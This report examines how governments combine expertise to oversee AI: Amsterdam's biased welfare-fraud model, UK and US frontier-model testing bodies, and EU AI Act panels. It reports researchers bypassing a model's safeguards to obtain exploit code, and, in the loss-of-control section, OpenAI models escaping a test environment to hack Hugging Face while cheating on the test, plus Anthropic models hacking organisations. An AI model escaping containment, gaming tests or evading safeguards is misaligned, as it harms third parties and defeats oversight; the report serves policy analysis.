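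Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted a better way to check welfare applications. Its caseworkers chose suspicious applications for investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check would choose the applications instead, and the city hoped for fewer investigations and a higher share that found a real error.

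The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets, past benefits and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the score.

The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that such records reflect old prejudices. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them. The records were also unrepresentative in how often people were flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were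 labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project, but the Participation Council called for it to stop in March 2022, after city staff had presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council was a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered the use of age discriminatory, objected to the lack of democratic control, and thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

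### How the city found bias and corrected it

In May 2022 the data scientists tested the model on about a year of real applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also checked the caseworkers' decisions, which cities rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

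Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

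The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. When groups differ in how many of their applications deserve investigation, improving a model by one of these measures tends to make it worse by another.

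To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women.

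### A live trial with two accounts of the result

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council agreed with him in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a system it had once expected to save €2.4 million a year.

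The accounts differ on how well the model found faulty applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than the old process and was barely better at picking the right ones. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register also describes the model as more accurate than staff, but it presents the pilot as still under way, so it isn't evidence of how the pilot turned out.

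They also differ on what the city could compare. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model fully replaced the old screening, which would have made a direct comparison impossible. The register describes staff checking the applications the model had flagged. If that was the only systematic check, nobody could reliably count the faulty applications the model did not flag.

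The journalists' version has better support, because Lighthouse Reports published its method and used the city's own counts, whereas Openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures. But the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them, which weakens the journalists' version. Part of the poor performance may have been easy to fix. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model flagged too many people because the score needed for a flag was too low. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer people, but the reversed bias had no such simple explanation.

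### Who saw what, and what was left to politics

The Participation Council raised the risk of discrimination two months before the data scientists measured it. It deserves credit for that and for getting age removed, although it did not identify the groups that the model would treat worst. It also objected that the whole exercise was out of proportion, but no bias test could have answered that objection because it was about the system's purpose.

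Only the data scientists could establish which groups the model disadvantaged and by how much. They also measured the caseworkers' bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory, but it could not measure this. De Zwart saw that the correction might leave smaller groups exposed, and the journalists later found the problem with parents. Nobody seems to have predicted that the bias would reverse, which emerged only when the city used the model on new applicants.

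The approvals may have seemed to settle more than they did. A data-protection body can judge whether a city is allowed to process certain information, but its approval does not show that a model will pick the right people, or that the city should be scoring them at all.

By November 2023, more expertise could not have settled the matter quickly. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing because the team could not rule out that the model discriminated. Somebody had to decide whether to risk discriminating against more applicants in the hope of a better system. Groot Wassink decided against it and said he would have found the bias very difficult to justify. Choosing which measure of fairness to equalise was also a political decision, but the city made it during development. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, first heard of the project in March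 2023, after years of work on it, and felt that officials were informing the council rather than consulting it.

Supporters of the project reply, reasonably, that the caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, points out that by cancelling Smart Check, the city chose to return to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. A draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists existing safeguards, including a check of every decision by a second person. Such a check may catch a bad decision, but someone who reads one file at a time will not see that the office wrongly flags too many women, because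 that requires a count across hundreds of files.

The reply is right that cancelling the model did not make the process fair. But it does not show that the city should have kept the model, which in the live trial was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers had been and was not clearly more accurate. The city could also have kept the project's test for bias, which was its most useful part, and applied it regularly to the caseworkers without any model.

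In January 2024 Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) said an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and that the city would consult organisations representing recipients until it had a replacement. Nationally, the argument about purpose continues alongside the technical work. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). Two months later the Dutch standards institute published voluntary methods for testing profiling algorithms for discrimination, which experts from government, research, civil society and private organisations had prepared together (NL Digital Government, *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available*, 2026).

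### Which tasks need all three

Nobody can know how Smart Check would have differed without the Participation Council, because the two cities' cases were not controlled experiments. Still, the cases and the model suggest that an institution needs all three kinds of expertise when a fault could lie in the software, in the rules or in the way people use the system, and nobody yet knows which.

The need for all three kinds of expertise is clearest when investigating unexplained harm. When welfare letters arrive too late, the cause could be a software setting, a legal deadline or the weekly post, and a team with only one kind of expert will tend to look in the place it knows. Deciding whether to use a system that judges people also takes all three. Recipients know what a needless investigation does to a household, data scientists can estimate how many there will be, and lawyers can say what the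 law permits and who must make the decision. When people are consulted also matters. The Participation Council first saw Smart Check about two years after design began, when it could get variables removed but could not change the system's aim.

Planning a live trial belongs in the same group. Amsterdam could have decided in advance how large a gap between groups would end the pilot, and how staff would check applications the model did not flag. Statisticians can calculate what size of gap the trial could detect, but their expertise does not settle how large a gap applicants should have to accept.

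Other tasks need fewer kinds of expertise. Engineers and lawyers can write a computing threshold for frontier models without consulting nurses. A complaints line needs officials who know the law and applicants who can say what confuses them, but a machine-learning engineer would add little. Chemists and evaluators can test whether a model helps with dangerous chemistry. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites research that supports keeping such teams specialised, because it found that individual ability tends to matter more than diversity when groups solve difficult technical problems, though the reverse tends to be true when they estimate a quantity. A city needs only a clerk with a checklist and enough time to find out whether an employer has posted its bias audit.

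Even where a task needs all three, the experts do not have to share an office. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups of problem solvers and found that mixing people of different abilities worked best throughout. But groups did better in the long run when people stayed close to others with the same knowledge, because this kept the network as a whole varied. A simulation is weak evidence about real agencies, but it is easy to see how they could lose this variety. A nurse who moves permanently to an engineering team may, after a few years, know and overlook the same things as the engineers.

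## Government testing bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American governments have each gathered technical specialists in a body that tests frontier models but cannot regulate them. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISSI was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026.

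A government can set up a testing body quickly, because it can hire testers without passing a new law. Developers may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to people who cannot fine them. But the body depends on others to act on its findings.

### From access to a decision

Neither body can compel a company to provide a model, so each test starts with an agreement. CAISSI had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Gold's CNN investigation, *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Testers also need time, computing power and access to the safeguards around a model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. The offer is generous,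 but testers who rely on a company for all of this will find it harder to risk a dispute with it.

The testing follows the steps described earlier, from choosing tasks to interpreting the score. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get round the model's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If testers report a weakness, the developer can fix it before release and may then credit them in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks.

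Testing before release cannot catch every risk. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, points out that some appear only once companies and public agencies are using a system.

The findings then have to reach somebody who can act on them. In the UK they go to other agencies and inform the work of regulators, but as of 2025 Britain had no equivalent of the EU AI Act, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In the US, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a process in which CAISI has little role. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that developers may voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. The director of the National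 Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". That decision draws on a classified test of the models' hacking ability, which the NSA develops with the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The order requires these agencies only to consult NIST, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

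### AISI's staff and connections

AISI started in 2023 with £100 million. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Transformer reports that AISI can pay more than the civil service usually does, and that its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI also piloted "Class Approvals", which let it hire specialists faster while keeping the normal interviews and oversight.

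It also advertises that it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. But Wallich told GovInsider that security clearance requirements can stop experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. A foreign specialist who finds a dangerous ability in a model might then be unable to attend the meeting about it. Wallich also thinks that hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels can cause the government to miss people with rare technical skills.

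AISI's training helps some of the officials who receive its findings understand them. Wallich and a colleague developed a course on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. A short course can give them a little interactional expertise.

AISI also has unusually direct links to people in power. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, so findings about hacking can reach the people who defend British networks.

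OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found. This is good evidence that AISI finds weaknesses that developers take seriously, but weaker evidence that CAISI does not, because developers choose what to put in a system card and the US government may keep some findings secret.

### CAISSI's money, directors and silence

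Published figures for CAISSI's budget differ mainly because of a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, split over two years, which brings the year's total to about $15 million. The Associated Press uses the lower figure and puts it at about one-eighth of AISI's budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Transformer uses the higher figure and says AISI has almost six times as much. The two comparisons imply that AISI receives roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

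Gold puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and AISI's at three times that, which fits AISI's 90 technical staff in 2025 but not its total of 250. CAISI's team has a strong reputation. In mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. Gold later described him as a former adviser to the centre.

CAISI's directors have changed even faster. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Fall resigned in July, although a Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director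 of NIST, became acting director, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. Engineers can run tests without one, but someone has to defend the results to cabinet secretaries, and Raman also has to run NIST.

A few days after the centre announced the three new agreements in May, it deleted the announcement from its website. Gold's sources say that the White House requested this because the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, says that the centre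 was expected to keep testing models internally.

There can be good reasons to keep such reports secret, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. But CAISI also tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, as NIST announced. Senator Ted Budd argued that the centre's published research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In a letter published by his office in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked the White House to let the centre publish again as far as possible. The chemistry benchmark DualChem still came out in October, but CAISI's partner Scale AI announced it.

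### How the US closed and reopened Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government made the kind of decision that a testing body should inform. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. British users lost access too, even though AISI had helped test the safeguards.

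The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

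CyberScoop reports that officials were still worried because Amazon's report had convinced them that people would soon get round the safeguards on more dangerous abilities. This fear is reasonable, because a minor bypass can be the first sign of a major one. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. CAISI could have helped settle the disagreement by running Amazon's method on Fable and older models, then trying to extend it to more harmful tasks.

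CAISSI's work probably had little influence on the order. Lutnick's department issued it, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence. Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect. Transformer's account reconstructs private discussions, so the details may be wrong, but it fits Gold's report that CAISSI was shut out of interagency meetings and Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern.

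Testing played a more visible part in the reopening. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISSI tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

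Even so, outsiders can't tell how much the tests influenced the government's decisions. After the partial reopening, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The public knows CAISSI's conclusion only from Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this about the old safeguards, it is hard to see what technical finding justified keeping the models offline for more than two weeks. A published report could have explained the apparent contradiction, or shown that the researchers' view was less favourable than Anthropic's summary.

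The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows licence requirements when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. There was also no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for every foreign national, whatever their country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

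The government had no procedure designed for withdrawing a model, so it adapted its export control powers. Anthropic, which opposed the order, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised the administration's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The government treated OpenAI's next model similarly, but without a formal order. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Transformer reports that CAISI again had only a peripheral role.

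### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to bring part of CAISSI closer to the people who make these decisions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, says that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

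Supporters of the move think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support their view, since CAISSI had tested Fable but apparently had no effective way to bring its results into the discussion. Officials who work near Cairncross and Kratsios may at least be able to give their views before the next order is issued. In Britain, Leung's role as the prime minister's adviser is one of AISI's strengths.

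Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could politicise the centre's work, and that someone might change or tone down its findings to please technology companies. Their evidence includes the fact that Cairncross, one of the two men the officials would report to, had helped to stop CAISSI's public reports. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also argues that the administration is too open to outside interests for people to trust its oversight of AI. An informal arrangement increases the risk of interference with findings, since there may be no record of who asked for a change.

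However, CAISSI already had little independence. While it was still fully inside the Commerce Department, the White House had removed one director within days and ended the centre's public reporting. The move could also give the centre more influence over decisions while taking away its freedom to report unwelcome results. The best sign that it had kept this freedom would be a published report that contradicted a White House decision or embarrassed a company the administration favours.

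It is also unclear who would act on CAISSI's advice. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes a new group that is headed by the director of national intelligence and includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. Clayton now coordinates the government's work on AI, while the NSA's director still decides which models the June order covers.

### How the two bodies compare

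AISI and CAISI have equally little authority, but they differ in skill, mostly because AISI is larger. Its 90 technical staff allow it to run separate teams on biology, hacking and safeguards, while CAISI has to choose which areas to leave out. CAISI may have an advantage on questions that involve American secrets. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only a government can properly test some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

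Neither body is independent in a strong sense. Both need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. AISI is also part of a government department, and its chief technology officer works for the prime minister. System cards that credit AISI give outsiders some evidence of what it has found, but there is currently much less evidence of what CAISI has found.

CAISI is also expected to promote American AI, which can conflict with testing it. When the US Department of Commerce set up the centre in its current form, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the spread and adoption of AI across the American economy first among its focus areas. A centre with this aim could still test honestly, but its staff would find it awkward to report that a leading American product was unsafe.

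AISI has better access to decision-makers in ordinary times. It is harder to judge whether it would keep that access in a crisis, because Britain has not had to make a decision like the one on Mythos and Fable. Even an adviser with easy access to the prime minister can lose an argument to a minister who wants a company to invest in the country.

### Proposals to strengthen CAISSI

Congress has considered establishing CAISSI in law, which would make it harder for a president to dismantle. On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would do this and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.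 He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many top technical experts the centre could hire, Roll Call reports. The bill would still need to pass the full House and the Senate. In November the Associated Press continued to put the centre's annual allocation at $10 million.

Transformer expects the bill mainly to let CAISSI continue its current work with more stability, which could help it recruit. Its responsibilities would be more secure, but officials could still ignore its findings. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISSI would also license private auditors of frontier models, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. Many Democrats objected to a section that would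 override state laws, and by the summer the draft had little chance of passing the current Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

The committee's bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some legislators would go further and move it to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience of national security work. Some in the administration want the NSA to lead the testing, since it has many cybersecurity specialists and already works with the centre. Horizon reports that OpenAI and other companies have argued for keeping evaluations in a civilian agency. The NSA's secrecy rules would complicate work with outside researchers and would probably make it harder for the centre to start publishing again.

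## How the European Union combines an enforcement office with expert panels

The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office strong powers over developers, whereas AISI and CAISI can test a frontier model but cannot make its developer change it. The Office has struggled to hire enough specialists to use its powers, but it can draw on advice from three other bodies that the Act created. National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems.

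| Body | Members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | European Commission staff | Request information, evaluate general-purpose models and prepare fines |
| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Issue formal alerts about a model and ask for a developer's documents |
| Advisory Forum | People from industry, academia and civil society | Give advice |
| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | Coordinate national authorities and give advice |
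| Market surveillance authorities | National regulators | Investigate high-risk systems and order corrections |
| Fundamental rights authorities | National bodies such as equality regulators | Obtain documents about high-risk systems and ask for tests |

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That was only two months before it could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

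### How the panel raises an alarm

The panel's main power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do this if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Even a model below the computing threshold can prompt an alert.

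*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows panel members to start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the panel, 31 of the 60 members, must approve it. Because this is a majority of all members rather than of votes cast, if 15 members take no part, the alert needs the support of 31 of the other 45, or about 69%. The panel's rules could make approval easier through a silence procedure, which usually treats members who don't object by a deadline as agreeing.

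The panel then sends the alert to the AI Office with its reasons and the relevant facts. The Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide what to do. It may then request information from the developer, evaluate the model, or ask for safeguards. The Commission may also designate the model as having systemic risk, which obliges its developer to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. If the Office acts, three panel members advise on the measures.

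The Office can also close the alert without taking any action. The regulation requires it to give reasons for refusing a request for documents but not for closing an alert, so 31 experts could agree that a model was dangerous and never learn why the Office disagreed.

### How the panel asks for documents

Panel members may need a developer's test records to confirm a suspicion. They cannot demand the records themselves, but they can ask the Commission to do so. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, must make the request, and at least a third of the panel (20 members) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the records are necessary for the task and that the request goes no further than the task requires.

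The AI Office again has two weeks to decide. It considers the developer's trade secrets and may refuse. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and her contributors can read them, for a limited time. The Office can still withhold them if it foresees a security risk. It must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions, which lets national governments notice if it keeps refusing.

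Requiring fewer votes for a request than for an alert makes sense, because asking for documents is less serious than warning that a model may be dangerous. But the Commission chooses the rapporteur for each task, after consulting the panel's chair, so members who begin an alert by themselves may have no rapporteur and therefore no way to ask for documents. They would also be unpaid, because the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

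The Office and the Commission's research centre also run the panel's secretariat, so the panel depends heavily on the same office it is supposed to warn. Giving the Office the final decision makes sense because the Commission has to defend its measures in court, and part-time advisers who do not answer for the consequences should not be able to force an investigation. But this does not explain why the Office can close an alert without giving reasons.

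### The meeting on loss of control

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and that they were trying to cheat on the test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

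On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to discuss incidents like these. The Commission says members also discussed how far people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The panel then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

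There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the 23 November meeting, does not mention one. It describes members still working out the scope of their first projects, on subjects such as hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Commission could be keeping an alert confidential, since the regulation allows it to withhold panel opinions that would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

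The lack of an alert does not mean the panel has failed, because an alert is most useful when the AI Office has overlooked something, and the Office already knew about these incidents. The experts also got their questions to the companies, apparently without using the formal procedure. This kind of cooperation is quick, but it depends on the Office wanting their help.

It is less clear whether the Act covers what happened. Uuk summarises a *New York Times* report that the Hugging Face attack fell into a murky area, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. Virkkunen disagrees, saying in an interview that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models", according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her argument is strongest for models already on sale, since their developers have continuing duties to manage systemic risk,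 and weaker for a model that no customer has used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats the legal question as open. The panel's engineers can explain how a model escaped, but lawyers will have to argue whether its developer broke the law by letting it escape.

Three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers signed an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted the EU to become better at checking what developers report about their computing and test results. Better checking would help with the current inquiry too, because the Office learns little from a company's answers if it cannot tell whether they are true.

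### Who sits on the panel

The Commission describes the panel's members as "leading technical experts". Their fields include testing what models can do, measuring computing power, cyberattacks, and developers' own security. The regulation also allows for experts on fundamental rights, equality and the sectors that use AI, "as appropriate". The panel includes legal knowledge; Maarten Herbosch, for example, has written about liability for AI agents. But the Commission's list of fields does not include welfare, hiring or medicine.

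At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries gets at least one seat if a qualified person applies, and none can have more than three. The current panel has 49 members from these countries and 11 from elsewhere, including two each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Every EU country has a member, and seven, including Germany, France and Poland, have three.

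These limits may exclude a fourth German who is better qualified than members from other countries, but they also bring in members from small countries whose regulators may have few other specialists to call on. The rules are also much more open than those for the AI Office's own staff, who must be EU citizens. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, can advise the Office but could not join its staff without EU citizenship.

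Most panel members work at universities, and the rest at organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. During their two-year terms, they cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations and can dismiss members who break the rules.

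The rules set no waiting period, so a researcher could leave a developer shortly before joining the panel, or go to work for one as soon as her term ends. They restrict an expert's own contracts with developers, but do not clearly cover an expert whose employer earns money by testing developers' models. Such an expert would probably have to declare this, and the Commission could keep her off a task involving one of those companies. Banning all such ties would be simpler, but it would exclude some of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

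### Why the Advisory Forum has less power

The Advisory Forum brings in a wider range of members, including small companies, academics and civil society organisations. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do standards bodies. But the Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, and its members had still not been named by the following April. In EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), 35 organisations and researchers called the Forum the only formal way for civil society to take part in implementing the Act.

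The AI Act Advisory Forum first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, in November, members elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other to represent non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The AI Office presented subjects it wanted advice on, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents. They also discussed the Forum's future work, so the Office does not fully control the agenda.

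However, the Forum has no equivalent of the qualified alert. Suppose a charity on the Forum hears from dozens of families whose teenagers have become dependent on an AI companion. The charity can describe the problem at a meeting, but it cannot make the AI Office decide within two weeks whether to investigate. An engineer on the Scientific Panel who finds the same problem in test results can ask colleagues to vote for an alert.

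This difference is reasonable to the extent that companies sit on the Forum, and one of them could use an alert to make trouble for a competitor. Alerts also concern general-purpose models, whose most serious risks often take technical tests to establish. But harmful manipulation is one of the panel's subjects, and people affected by an AI companion may notice the effects before any tester does. The Commission could reserve alerts for the panel and still promise the Forum a written answer when its members report a pattern of such effects.

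People outside the panel have other ways to get a problem considered. The panel can hold hearings with outside groups if at least three members request one and the chair agrees to ask for it. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other developers' models. The charity could complain directly or persuade a panel member to take up the families' reports. In either case, someone else decides whether the families' experience leads to an investigation.

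The national authorities that protect fundamental rights give people affected by high-risk systems stronger representation. An equality body that suspects that a hiring system discriminates can obtain the documentation the Act requires. If that is not enough to establish what happened, it can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. This connects applicants' experience with technical evidence and the power to act, although applicants still depend on the equality body to take up their case.

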